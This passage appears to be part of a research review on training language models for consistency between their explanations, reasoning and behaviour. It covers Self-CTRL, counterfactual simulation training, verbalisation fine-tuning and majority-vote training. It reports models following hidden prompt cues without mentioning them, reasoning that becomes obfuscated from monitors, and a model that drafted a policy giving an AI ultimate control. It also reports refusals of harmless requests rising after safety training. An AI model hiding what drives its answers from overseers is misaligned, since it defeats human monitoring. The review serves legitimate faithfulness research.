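An older method tests an explanation by what it implies about other questions. If a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) built training data from such expectations. GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions that the first explanation should answer, and Claude 2 answered them in line with that explanation. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the resulting data.

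Consistency was measured with a simulator, a second model that reads an explanation and predicts the first model's answers to new questions. The share of answers that matched the predictions rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Accuracy also rose by two to three points on average, but this gain may have come from knowledge supplied by GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were much stronger than Llama-2. When Llama-2 generated its own training data, consistency improved by 4.4% in relative terms while accuracy fell by 5.4%.

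Unlike the word-importance scores, this consistency score was weakly correlated with whether an answer was right. The correlation after training was 0.185, which is too weak to identify individual errors. The datasets where consistency improved most were also no more likely than the others to improve in accuracy.

The training did not control whether the explanation or the answers changed. In one case, the model's explanation became more precise. In another, the explanation barely changed, but the answers to the related questions did. This matters in Chen and colleagues' penguin example, where the answer they give as consistent is that penguins can fly. The method would copy the explanation's mistake into the new answer, because the explanation was the reference.

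### Self-CTRL

When asked, Llama-3.1-8B said it would not respond to requests involving discrimination, but it then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues use reinforcement learning to make such general statements consistent with the model's behaviour. The developer can choose whether training changes the statements or the behaviour.

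Each training example has two prompts in separate contexts. One asks the model to describe how it handles a kind of request, and the other is a request of that kind. The model writes the explanation, e, and the response, y, each without seeing the other. If both prompts were in one conversation, the model could make its response match the explanation it had just written, which would reveal little about how it responds to users who never ask for an explanation.

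Training aims to raise the average consistency score, φ(e, y). Pres and colleagues split this objective into two one-sided losses:

L_explanation = −E[φ(e, y) log p(e | question about conduct)]

L_behaviour = −E[φ(e, y) log p(y | request)]

E is the average over sampled pairs. Minimising the first loss makes high-scoring explanations more likely, and minimising the second does the same for responses. A mixture trains both:

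L = m × L_behaviour + (1 − m) × L_explanation

Setting m to 0 trains only explanations, and setting it to 1 trains only behaviour. Pres and colleagues also tried 0.5. (They call this number λ, but it only divides the training between the two sides and doesn't weigh consistency against a pointwise loss.)

### Coins with a hidden bias

The first experiment used 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. Pres and colleagues taught the model to write realistic sequences of flips for every coin but to state the bias of only half the coins.

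| Coins | Number | Taught to write flips | Taught to state the bias | Given consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 50 | yes | yes | no |
| Experimental | 40 | yes | no | yes |
| Held-out | 10 | yes | no | no |

They then trained only the explanations. For each experimental coin, they scored ten candidate biases against a sequence of flips that the model had written separately.

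Pres and colleagues measured success with R², which is 1 when the stated biases exactly match the model's own flips and 0 when they do no better than stating the average bias for every coin. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the experimental coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the held-out coins. A comparison model that had learned the true biases of all 90 other coins reached 0.62 on the held-out ones, so consistency training carried over to new coins about as well as training on correct labels did.

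Ten coins and one random seed are not enough to show a real difference between 0.64 and 0.62. R² also depends on the choice of coins. Before consistency training, the model scored much better on the held-out coins than on the experimental ones, although it had learned both in the same way. Even so, this is the cleanest result for Self-CTRL, because a formula scores the answers, the true biases are known, and a vague answer can't get full marks.

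### Rules about refusing requests

The second experiment used 756 requests from SpecEval, a dataset that tests whether models follow stated principles. Pres and colleagues grouped the requests into ten categories, such as privacy and harmful activity, and kept two out of training. For each request, the model also had to state its rule for that category, including what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions.

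The eight judges that scored responses against these rules were the original Llama model run under different prompts. Four prompts favoured a moral outlook, such as utilitarianism, and the other four rejected one. The score φ was the average probability the judges gave to "yes" when asked whether the response followed the rule.

The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash as an outside auditor. It read the model's rule and wrote some requests that the model should refuse under that rule and others that it should grant. The top row below gives the share of expected refusals that occurred. HarmBench, in the third row, is a set of harmful requests for testing whether a model refuses.

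| | Untrained | Explanation training | Mixed | Behaviour training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected refusals that occurred | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Gain in prediction from reading the rule | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| HarmBench failures | 15.0% | under 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

The rise from 36% to 92% probably overstates how well the method works, because Pres and colleagues chose their training settings using a smaller version of the same test. The trained rules also tended to name extreme harms, such as instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, so an auditor who reads such a rule will write requests that most models already refuse.

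The second row is better evidence, because Gemini wrote its 400 borderline requests without seeing the rules. It predicted each response once with the rule and once without it. The gain is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without rule) / (1 − accuracy without rule)

Without a rule, Gemini predicted the untrained model's responses with 73.0% accuracy. A gain of −0.09 means that reading the rule lowered this to about 71%. After explanation training, Gemini's accuracy was 73.2% without the rule and about 95% with it. However, a rule listing only extreme refusals would also predict well if the model granted nearly every borderline request.

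Behaviour training cut HarmBench failures from 15.0% to 0.5%. Pres and colleagues say it did not substantially increase refusals of harmless requests, but refusals in ordinary conversations rose from 1% to 10%, an increase many users would notice. General knowledge hardly changed under any version of the training.

### Vague and irrelevant rules

To further guard against rules like "be safe", Pres and colleagues merged overlapping principles into broader categories so that the model couldn't give the same answer for all of them. They also told the judges to reject any rule that did not address the topic of the request.

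The judges didn't always apply that instruction. When asked about human control over AI, the explanation-trained model said it would not give instructions for hacking credit card systems or describe suicide methods. It then drafted a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. All eight judges approved, although the model's stated rule had nothing to do with the request. A careful reader could infer from the omission that the model had no limit in this area, but the model did not say so.

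The consistency score can rise without making the rules much more useful. Qwen3-8B's score reached about 0.8, similar to Llama's, but its rules improved Gemini's predictions very little. Qwen3-8B refused too few requests to test its rules properly.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that training covers only behaviour that appears in the samples, so the rules may miss rare behaviour, and that their experiments did not include deliberately adversarial requests. This limits the method's use for finding jailbreaks. They also note that rewarding behaviour that is easy to describe could discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

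### Whether to change the words or the conduct

The choice between training a model's behaviour and training its explanations matters most when its stated rule is better than its behaviour. One SpecEval request asked the model to read university applicants' personal statements and flag minority candidates who might struggle with the university's traditional values. The untrained model's rule excluded promoting discrimination, but the model offered to help anyway, and all eight judges marked this as inconsistent. After either kind of training, the judges gave the model full marks for consistency. Behaviour training made it refuse, while after explanation training it still engaged with the task, but under a rule that excluded only extreme content such as suicide instructions and recipes for explosives.

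Explanation training therefore makes the model more honest about its behaviour but doesn't directly improve that behaviour. The honesty is still valuable because the new rule gives a developer reason to suspect that the model has no effective limit on discriminatory screening, which the old rule hid. However, the model no longer states the standard it should have met. If a developer later trained the model's behaviour to match the new rule, the model would learn to meet a worse standard.

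Behaviour training makes a model follow whatever rule it states. This helped on HarmBench because Llama's stated rules were generally more cautious than its behaviour. But the consistency term doesn't check whether a rule is right, so a model that states a harmful rule would learn to follow it, just as the bird rule leads a model to answer that penguins can fly.

A vague rule also does little to constrain behaviour. Pres and colleagues suggest that training on such rules pushes the model toward generic good behaviour, and one of their control runs supports this. That run rewarded responses that the model endorsed, without using a stated rule, and did slightly better than behaviour training on the auditor's test. The safety gain may therefore come more from the model's general sense of a good response than from consistency with a particular rule.

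In their position paper, Pres and colleagues propose that the two directions should help each other, because better-aligned models are easier to explain and more explainable models are easier to control. The experiments give this limited support. Behaviour training made the model easier to predict without a rule, raising Gemini's accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5%. But accuracy fell to about 72% when Gemini read the rule, so the model had become more predictable without describing itself any better.

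Training should change the model's statement if it is meant as a description of the behaviour, and change the behaviour if the statement is meant as a standard. People should write or approve any such standard instead of taking whatever the model produces. A sensible order would be to train the explanations first, use them to find unacceptable behaviour, and then train the behaviour to follow an approved rule.

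Mixed training doesn't make that decision, and the behaviour and the explanation can both change at once. In the admissions case, the mixed model refused the request but also narrowed its rule to graphic violence and sexual content. The judges gave this full marks too, although nothing in the rule would lead a reader to expect a refusal. They were scoring whether the model complied with its rule, and a refusal can't break a rule that only lists what the model will not write.

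### Keeping explanations up to date

A model's behaviour can also change while the model learns to explain it, so labels collected before training may no longer be accurate. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this is less of a problem than it seems, as long as training also keeps the behaviour roughly the same.

They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change if a particular cue were removed from the prompt. The correct explanation came from running the original model with and without the cue. The training loss was

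−log p(correct explanation) + β × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The KL term reduced the drift in the model's answers but did not eliminate it. Guo and colleagues examined cases where the behaviour of the original and trained models called for different explanations. The trained model's explanation fitted its own current behaviour in 79% of these cases for hints on multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though all the labels it was trained on described the original model. Without the KL term, explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

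The model's explanations also adjusted when other training changed its behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer nonsense questions while it learned to explain its answers to real ones. It then explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions with 90.5% accuracy, despite having no explanation labels for them. A developer might therefore be able to reuse one set of explanation labels throughout training.

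It is less clear why this works. Guo and colleagues propose that, for this to work, labels must agree closely enough with the model's current behaviour. When they added random errors to the labels, the effect disappeared once agreement fell to 60%. But the effect persisted when all the labels came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correct explanations matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Accuracy in that experiment fell from 88% to 69%. An experiment with different learning rates also produced evidence against the proposal, so agreement alone can't explain the effect.

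These questions are narrower than the ones users would want to ask. Each question names the cue, so the model only has to predict whether and how removing the cue would change its answer. It doesn't have to identify which part of the prompt influenced it.

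## Making written reasoning reveal what drives the answer

A chain of thought is most useful for oversight when it reveals an influence that nobody has asked about. Rewarding reasoning that fits the answer does not ensure this, because a model can work backwards from the answer to a justification, as in the trigonometry problem with the added hint. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the prompt marks the wrong option, "four times as much", as correct. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed the comment and wrote only that this was the correct answer. If it had added that gravity grows with the square of the Sun's mass, its reasoning would have supported its answer, but the reasoning would have been false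 and would still have left out the comment.

### Rewarding agreement within one response

Several recent methods reward agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer, mostly in models that answer questions about images. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding only correct answers in reinforcement learning left many responses whose reasoning didn't support the answer. In those responses, the answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. *CORA* therefore trains a small classifier to estimate the probability that the reasoning leads to the answer, and uses it as an extra reward.

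The table shows what this did to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two sets of questions, compared with the same training without the extra reward.

| Answer and reasoning | MathVision | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasoning agrees | 9.1% → 15.5% | 62.6% → 73.6% |
| Wrong, reasoning agrees | 30.2% → 53.8% | 21.0% → 22.7% |
| Correct, reasoning disagrees | 1.5% → 1.0% | 12.9% → 2.9% |
| Wrong, reasoning disagrees | 59.2% → 29.8% | 3.6% → 1.0% |

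(Elsewhere the paper gives much lower rates of disagreement on MathVision, 15.8% and 8.3%, possibly because it leaves out responses without a readable answer there.)

On MathVision, the share of responses whose reasoning agreed with a wrong answer rose almost four times as much as the share whose reasoning agreed with a correct one. Among all responses whose reasoning agreed with the answer, 23% were correct before and 22% after, so agreement became more common but no better a sign of a correct answer. The PuzzleVQA result looks better because most of the correct answers that had lacked supporting reasoning gained it. But accuracy rose by only about one point, and the classifier can't distinguish whether the model now derives those answers from its reasoning or justifies them afterwards.

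The consistency reward can also outweigh the original one. When Cao and colleagues added the two, disagreement fell to about 1% or less on three of five tests, but accuracy on all five was one to three points lower than with their final method. Late in training, the sampled responses to a question are often all correct or all incorrect, so they differ only in consistency. The final method compares responses on each reward separately and gives the consistency comparison at most half the weight of the comparison on the original reward.

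In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a more demanding test. After the model has answered, they shuffle the answer options and ask it to answer again from the same reasoning. The highest reward requires both answers to agree and be correct. On MMVU, a set of questions about videos, rewarding only correctness had lowered agreement between reasoning and answer from 82.3% to 79.7%, and the new reward brought it to 82.8%. Accuracy was also 2.2 points higher on video questions and 1.5 points higher on mathematics than with the correctness-only reward. But the model can still see the video when it answers the second time, so it could pass the test while ignoring its reasoning.

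Models do sometimes ignore their reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a chain of thought short after each token and measure the probability of the model's final answer at that point:

importance = (1/T) × Σₖ JSD(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability of the final answer after k tokens, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities. The score is zero if the answer is as likely after the first token as after the last, which means the reasoning made no difference. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model gives the same answer when it sees only the reasoning as when it sees both the reasoning and the question.

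Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with rewards for correct answers. The importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. Adding rewards for importance and sufficiency raised both and kept the accuracy gains, which makes them sounder training targets than agreement alone.

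Reasoning may leave something out even if the model uses it and others can follow it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* defines a further property, completeness, which holds if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once someone has read the reasoning. A hint that affects the answer but isn't mentioned in the reasoning violates completeness. The paper changes the training update rather than the reward, for example by stopping gradients from strengthening the direct attention path from the prompt to the answer. In its experiments, this made the use of hints and other shortcuts more visible in the reasoning.

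### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts test the reasoning against a second prompt. Their method, counterfactual simulation training (CST), rewards a chain of thought if it lets a simulator predict what the model will answer to a different question. For the question about the Sun, it works as follows:

1. Make a pair of prompts. The original contains the misleading comment, and the counterfactual is the same question without it.
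2. Run the model on both. Suppose it answers "four times" to the original and "twice" to the counterfactual.
3. Show a simulator the original question, the model's reasoning and answer, and the counterfactual question, and have it predict the second answer. Then repeat the prediction without showing the reasoning.
4. If the prediction made with the reasoning is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning to say how the comment affected the answer. Allow up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
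5. Train the model on the successful version as a positive example and the misleading one as a negative example. Then repeat the process with the trained model, for up to six rounds.

Reasoning that justifies the answer without revealing what drove it now misleads the simulator. If the reasoning argues that gravity grows with the square of the mass, the simulator will wrongly expect "four times" again. Reasoning that falsely says the comment decided the answer also misleads the simulator, which will predict a change that doesn't happen.

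Hase and Potts treat the model's behaviour as the reference and train its words to match, as Self-CTRL does in its explanation training. They also train the model on some of its own responses to the counterfactual prompts to keep its counterfactual answers from drifting.

The loss for one pair of examples is

−R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

where x is the original prompt, r⁺ and y⁺ are the reasoning and answer in the positive example, and r⁻ and y⁻ are those in the negative one. The first part makes the positive example more likely, and the second makes the negative one less likely. The small constant ε prevents the logarithm of zero. Here λ, set to 0.4, weighs the negative examples against the positive ones. Values of 0.1 and 1 gave similar results.

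R depends on how the two predictions in step 3 compare. Many predictions are easy without the reasoning, because most answers don't change when the cue is removed. Hase and Potts therefore set R to 5 when the reasoning changes a prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

A large R rewards the model for being influenced by the cue as well as for disclosing that influence. This is because reasoning can correct a prediction only when the answer alone is misleading, which usually means that the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts found that values above 5 could make the model follow cues more often, while a value of 5 kept the rate roughly constant in large models. Training may therefore leave a sycophantic model sycophantic but make its sycophancy easier to detect.

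### How far the improvement extends

For cues, the simulator acts as a monitor that has to detect when a cue has changed the answer. Hase and Potts score it by G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and specificity. Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A monitor that flags every answer scores zero, as does one that flags none.

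On MMLU questions with cues, CST raised this score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. The paper's abstract calls these accuracy points. The gain was at least 31 points on each of four other datasets. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor's recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A monitor that saw only the answers barely improved, so the change was in the reasoning. Task accuracy usually changed by at most two points.

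Prompting achieved much less. The best prompt told Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked and gained 11 points, compared with 36 for CST.

Rewriting the reasoning in step 4 was also much faster than reinforcement learning alone, which relies on the model producing good reasoning by itself. The monitor's score reached 78% in two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten with reinforcement learning. On cues absent from training, the score levelled off at 81% with rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, whereas with rewriting it was 133.

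The results are much weaker when the second prompt is a different question instead of the same question without a cue. For these general counterfactuals, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least instead of the most. Simulator accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four main datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without the reasoning, rather than from better explanations. On the other two, reading the reasoning added 1.5 points to the simulator's accuracy before training, and 2.4 and 3.0 points afterwards. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

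An experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They moved the cue from the original prompt to the counterfactual, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue it couldn't see would affect it. The model ended up guessing which cue to discuss, and reasoning that discusses a comment doesn't help a simulator if the counterfactual cites a professor instead. A related question can differ from the original in many ways, and the model can't know which of them its reasoning should cover.

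CST also failed on cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers nearly as often as cues in favour of an option, 18% of the time versus 22%. But training raised the monitor's score only from 53% to 57% for cues against an option, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour. The model learned its training examples perfectly but did not generalise to new questions with the same cues. Hase and Potts connect this failure to language models' trouble with negation. Because of this result, a developer can't assume that a model whose reasoning reveals the influence of one kind of cue will also reveal the influence of another.

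Being able to predict a model's answers from its reasoning also doesn't prove that the reasoning describes how the model reached them. After CST, gpt-oss-120b wrote that the Sun's pull would double and that the comment seemed physically wrong, but it followed the comment anyway. The model may have worked out one answer and overridden it, or it may have learned to write this way about comments. A monitor can use the admission in either case, but a researcher studying the model's internal computation needs other evidence.

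### Training the model to mention cues

An earlier method, verbalisation fine-tuning (VFT), trains a model more directly to acknowledge a cue's influence. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) find cases where a cue changed the model's answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. A stronger model then edits the reasoning from the clean prompt as little as possible, so that it acknowledges the cue and ends in the cued answer. The original model is trained on the edited text. Where the cue made no difference, the model is trained to repeat its reasoning from the clean prompt, as in BCT.

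Turpin and colleagues tested whether this would persist through later training that encourages a model to exploit cues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two cues, then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers whenever a cue pointed to them. All versions of the model learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time. The table covers the five cues left out of the initial training.

| Initial training | Mentions before reinforcement learning | Mentions afterwards | Undetected cue-following afterwards |
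|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| BCT | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The first two columns of figures give the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the cue. The last column is

(1 − share that mention the cue) × share of answers that follow the cue

which for VFT is (1 − 0.94) × 1.00 = 6%. Before the reinforcement learning, BCT had the lowest figure, 2.5% compared with 6% for VFT and 9% for the untrained model, because it had nearly stopped the model from following cues. BCT is therefore the better choice by this measure if nothing later rewards cue-following, and the worst of the three if something does.

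After VFT but before reinforcement learning, the model avoided claiming an influence in 97% of cases where there was none. By the end of reinforcement learning, it mentioned cues almost every time, which was accurate only because it followed them every time. Its admissions were also less informative, since it often mentioned a cue without saying what the answer would otherwise have been. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, reasoning about possible exploits might lead a model to exploits it would not otherwise have found.

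Hase and Potts compared the two methods on MMLU with gpt-oss-120b. CST raised the monitor's score by 27 points, and VFT raised it by 5. The comparison favours CST because CST trains on the simulator's predictions, and it leaves out the later reinforcement learning that VFT was designed for. Still, VFT did worse on both false alarms and recall, which suggests that checking whether an admission predicts behaviour works better than checking whether the reasoning contains one.

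### How copying a clean answer hides the cue

The BCT row in Turpin and colleagues' results was an early sign of obfuscation, in which a model learns not to mention a cue that still influences it. Imran and colleagues studied this directly by taking only the questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the cued option, and counting how many responses mentioned the cue at all. BCT substantially reduced these mentions in both models they tested, on the cue used in training and on average across five others.

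BCT makes the model less likely to mention the cue because its training target is a response to the clean prompt, which can't mention the cue. Any probability the model gives to different text raises the loss. Suppose that at some point the model has a 20% chance of starting a sentence about the user's suggestion. The target token can then have a probability of at most 80%, so the loss at that token is at least −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Training reduces this loss by making the sentence less likely.

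The penalty is the same even if the sentence goes on to reject the suggestion. BCT therefore discourages a model from writing "the user prefers C, but the evidence favours D", even though developers would want it to. On-policy consistency training probably applies similar pressure, because its teacher is given only the clean prompt and would assign a very low probability to a remark about a cue that isn't there.

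Chance could explain part of the drop in mentions. Imran and colleagues tested the models on Humanity's Last Exam, where both were right at most a quarter of the time, so some answers would switch by chance. If BCT removes much of the cue's influence, chance accounts for more of the remaining switches, and in those cases there is no influence to report. But chance can't explain the whole drop. In GPT OSS 20B, BCT didn't significantly reduce average switching on the five other cues, yet mentions fell there too. Control models trained in the same way but without cues kept mentioning cues at close to the original rate, so the consistency objective caused the drop rather than fine-tuning in general.

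### Matching rates instead of text

Imran and colleagues' remedy, rate matching, compares only how often the model chooses the cued option with and without the cue. For each question, the model writes N responses to the cued prompt and N to the clean one. T is 1 if a response chooses the cued option and 0 otherwise. The average of T is called p_cued for the cued prompt and p_clean for the clean prompt, and p_clean serves as the reference.

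The aim is to minimise half the squared gap between the rates:

½(p_cued − p_clean)²

With p_clean held fixed, the slope of this expression with respect to p_cued is p_cued − p_clean. That sets the direction and size of the correction. Each response then gets a share of it according to how far its own T lies from the average, T − p_cued. Reversing the sign, so that a reward closes the gap, gives

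reward = −(p_cued − p_clean) × (T − p_cued)

Suppose the model chooses the cued option in 40% of responses to the cued prompt and 5% of responses to the clean one, a gap of 0.35. A response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.14. The rewards average to zero, since 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.6 × 0.14, so training only shifts probability from responses that follow the cue to those that don't.

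If the cued rate fell to 2%, below the clean rate, the signs would reverse and choosing the cued option would earn about +0.03. The training aims to make the model treat the two prompts equally, so it would also correct a model that learned to avoid whatever the user suggests.

The formula does not depend on the reasoning. A response that discusses the user's suggestion and rejects it gets +0.14, the same as one that never mentions it. The method can also work without a clean prompt by pulling the rates on several versions of a question toward their average, though Imran and colleagues did not test this.

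The experiments compared rate matching with BCT on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT OSS 20B. The training cue was an argument for a wrong option, presented as someone else's. The test used that cue and five others: a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, a wrong answer attributed to the model's previous turn, black squares marking the answers, and wrongly labelled examples.

| | BCT | Rate matching |
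|---|---|---|
| Training questions with a cue | 2,048 | 64 |
| Influence of the trained cue | larger reduction | smaller reduction |
| Average influence of other cues, Llama | reduced | reduced equally |
| Average influence of other cues, GPT OSS | no significant change | reduced |
| Average mentions of other cues, Llama | reduced | no significant change |
| Average mentions of other cues, GPT OSS | reduced | increased |

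BCT's poor average on GPT OSS came mainly from the previous-turn cue, which became more influential after training. It was the only cue that involved more than one turn of conversation.

Rate matching needs few questions but many responses. With N = 128, the 64 questions required 64 × 2 × 128 = 16,384 responses, whereas BCT trained on 4,096 examples, half of them ordinary instructions. Rate matching is most attractive when there is enough computing power but few suitable questions.

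In one case, mentions still fell after rate matching, with GPT OSS referring less often to the trained cue on questions where the cue changed its answer. Imran and colleagues point out that the reward can't separate two habits that nearly always occur together. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses follow the cue and get −0.21 each, while the other 60 get +0.14. Suppose also that 30 of those 40 mention the cue and none of the other 60 do. Every response that mentions the cue then gets −0.21, while the 70 that don't mention it average (10 × −0.21 + 60 × 0.14)/70 = +0.09. Training would make mentions rarer even though mentions aren't part of the reward. If followers and non-followers mentioned the cue equally often, the average reward for a mention would be zero.

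*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows more generally that training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning reveal less about what drives its answers. Imran and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for mentioning a detected cue, but have not tried it. Such a reward would probably need a penalty for false mentions, like the one in CST, because the reinforcement learning results for VFT show that a model can easily end up mentioning cues every time.

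## When consistent answers are wrong

People train models for consistency in the hope that this will also make them right more often. The usual argument is that there are many ways to be wrong, so wrong answers will conflict with each other while correct answers will agree. This works only if the answers don't share the same errors, and a language model often repeats an error across its answers.

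Suppose a question has one right answer and nine wrong ones, and two people each get it right 30% of the time. If each picks a wrong answer at random when mistaken, they agree on the right answer 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and on a wrong one 9 × (0.7/9)² = 5.4% of the time. An answer they agree on is right 62% of the time, about twice as often as either person alone. But if both learned the same wrong answer from the same book and give it whenever they are mistaken, they agree on it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right only 16% of the time, so their agreement makes it less likely to be right.

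When a language model answers the same question several times, arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong numbers, but a misconception that is common in the training text tends to produce the same wrong answer every time. Sampling again doesn't correct the misconception, because every sample comes from the same parameters.

### Five votes on a two-choice question

Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one with probability p. With five independent samples, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

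10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.6 this comes to 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. At p = 0.4 it comes to about 32%. The vote helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on the others, and more samples strengthen both effects. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) state in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* that, with two options, the vote converges on the right answer as the number of samples grows only if p is above one half. With more options, the right answer only has to be the most common one. If a model is right 30% of the time, the vote still picks the right answer when each wrong answer is less common than that, but picks a wrong one when 40% of the samples share the same mistake.

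Training on the majority answer makes the effect permanent. The table shows this for a model that initially answers half its questions correctly 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. In each round, the model answers every question five times, takes a majority vote, and is trained to give each answer as often as it wins such votes.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
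|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first half | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy, second half | 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two samples agree | 52% | 57% | 70% | 91% | 99.8% |

Agreement nearly doubles, but accuracy doesn't change. If 70% of the questions had been in the first group, accuracy would have risen from 54% to about 70%. In this simple model, training can raise accuracy only to the share of questions on which the right answer is already the most common. A real model shares its parameters across questions, so correct pseudo-labels on some questions can also improve its answers to others, and wrong ones can make them worse.

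This suggests checking, before training, how much more accurate the majority vote is than a single sample. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own consensus, and says that small instruction-tuned models suit the method because this gap is large for them. A model that already gives its majority answer nearly every time has little to gain from such training.

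### Voting as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the simplest consistency reward gives 1 to each sampled answer that matches the majority and 0 to the rest. Test-time reinforcement learning applies this reward to the unlabelled test questions. The reward pushes the model toward the majority answer until all its samples agree, whether or not that answer is correct. A model could also get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question, and Pres and colleagues advise against training for consistency alone because of degenerate solutions like this.

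The best results for training on votes come from subjects where the condition on errors plausibly holds. Self-consistency preference optimisation (Prasad and colleagues), which trains a model to prefer its frequent answers to its rare ones, nearly matched training on correct answers on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, it made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model outperform the 70-billion-parameter version. Mathematics and logic puzzles have many possible wrong answers, few of which are popular beliefs. It would be a mistake to expect the same gains on questions about, for example, common medical myths.

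### Regenerating part of an answer

Iwase and colleagues also found that models repeated correct answers more often than wrong ones when they rewrote the end of their reasoning. They cut each chain of thought after three quarters of its length and had the model write the rest again. The difference in repetition, which can be measured without labels, appeared in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four sets of hard mathematics and science problems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, repeated 66% of its correct answers and 22% of its wrong ones on olympiad-level science problems.

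This can rescue some questions that an ordinary vote would lose. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B is right 40% of the time on a two-choice question and repeats its answers at those rates. It gives the right answer twice in 0.40 × 0.66 = 26% of attempts and the wrong one twice in 0.60 × 0.22 = 13%. A vote that gives extra weight to repeated answers therefore picks the right one. In general, with two options, the weighted vote settles on the truth if

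p > r_wrong / (r_correct + r_wrong)

where the two r's are the rates at which wrong and correct answers come back. Here the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. For the weakest combination, an NVIDIA model that repeated 45% of correct answers and 37.5% of wrong ones, it falls only to 45%.

Wrong answers still recurred between 14% and 62% of the time, so repetition is far from proof that an answer is correct. The averages also include only problems on which the model initially gave at least one correct and one wrong answer. They therefore exclude problems the model always gets wrong, which are the worst case for consistency training. Iwase and colleagues used repetition to weight votes but did not train on it. A model rewarded for repeating its answers might learn to repeat the wrong ones too, and repetition would then no longer help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

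### Contrast-consistent search

Voting compares a model's answers to one question. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a more ambitious method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks inside the model for the logical structure of truth. A model may write false things because it imitates people who believe them, or because raters liked how they sounded. Burns and colleagues hoped to read what the model "knows" from its activations instead of relying on what it writes.

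For each yes-or-no question, CCS makes two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and records the model's activations on each. It then subtracts the average "yes" activation from the "yes" group and the average "no" activation from the "no" group, to remove the difference caused by the answer word itself. Finally, without changing the language model, it trains a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a probability that the statement is true.

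With p⁺ and p⁻ for the probe's two probabilities, the loss for one question is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is the same squared penalty as in the earlier p and q example. On its own, it allows the probe to assign 0.5 to every statement, so the second part rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability toward zero. Both parts are zero only when one statement gets 1 and the other gets 0.

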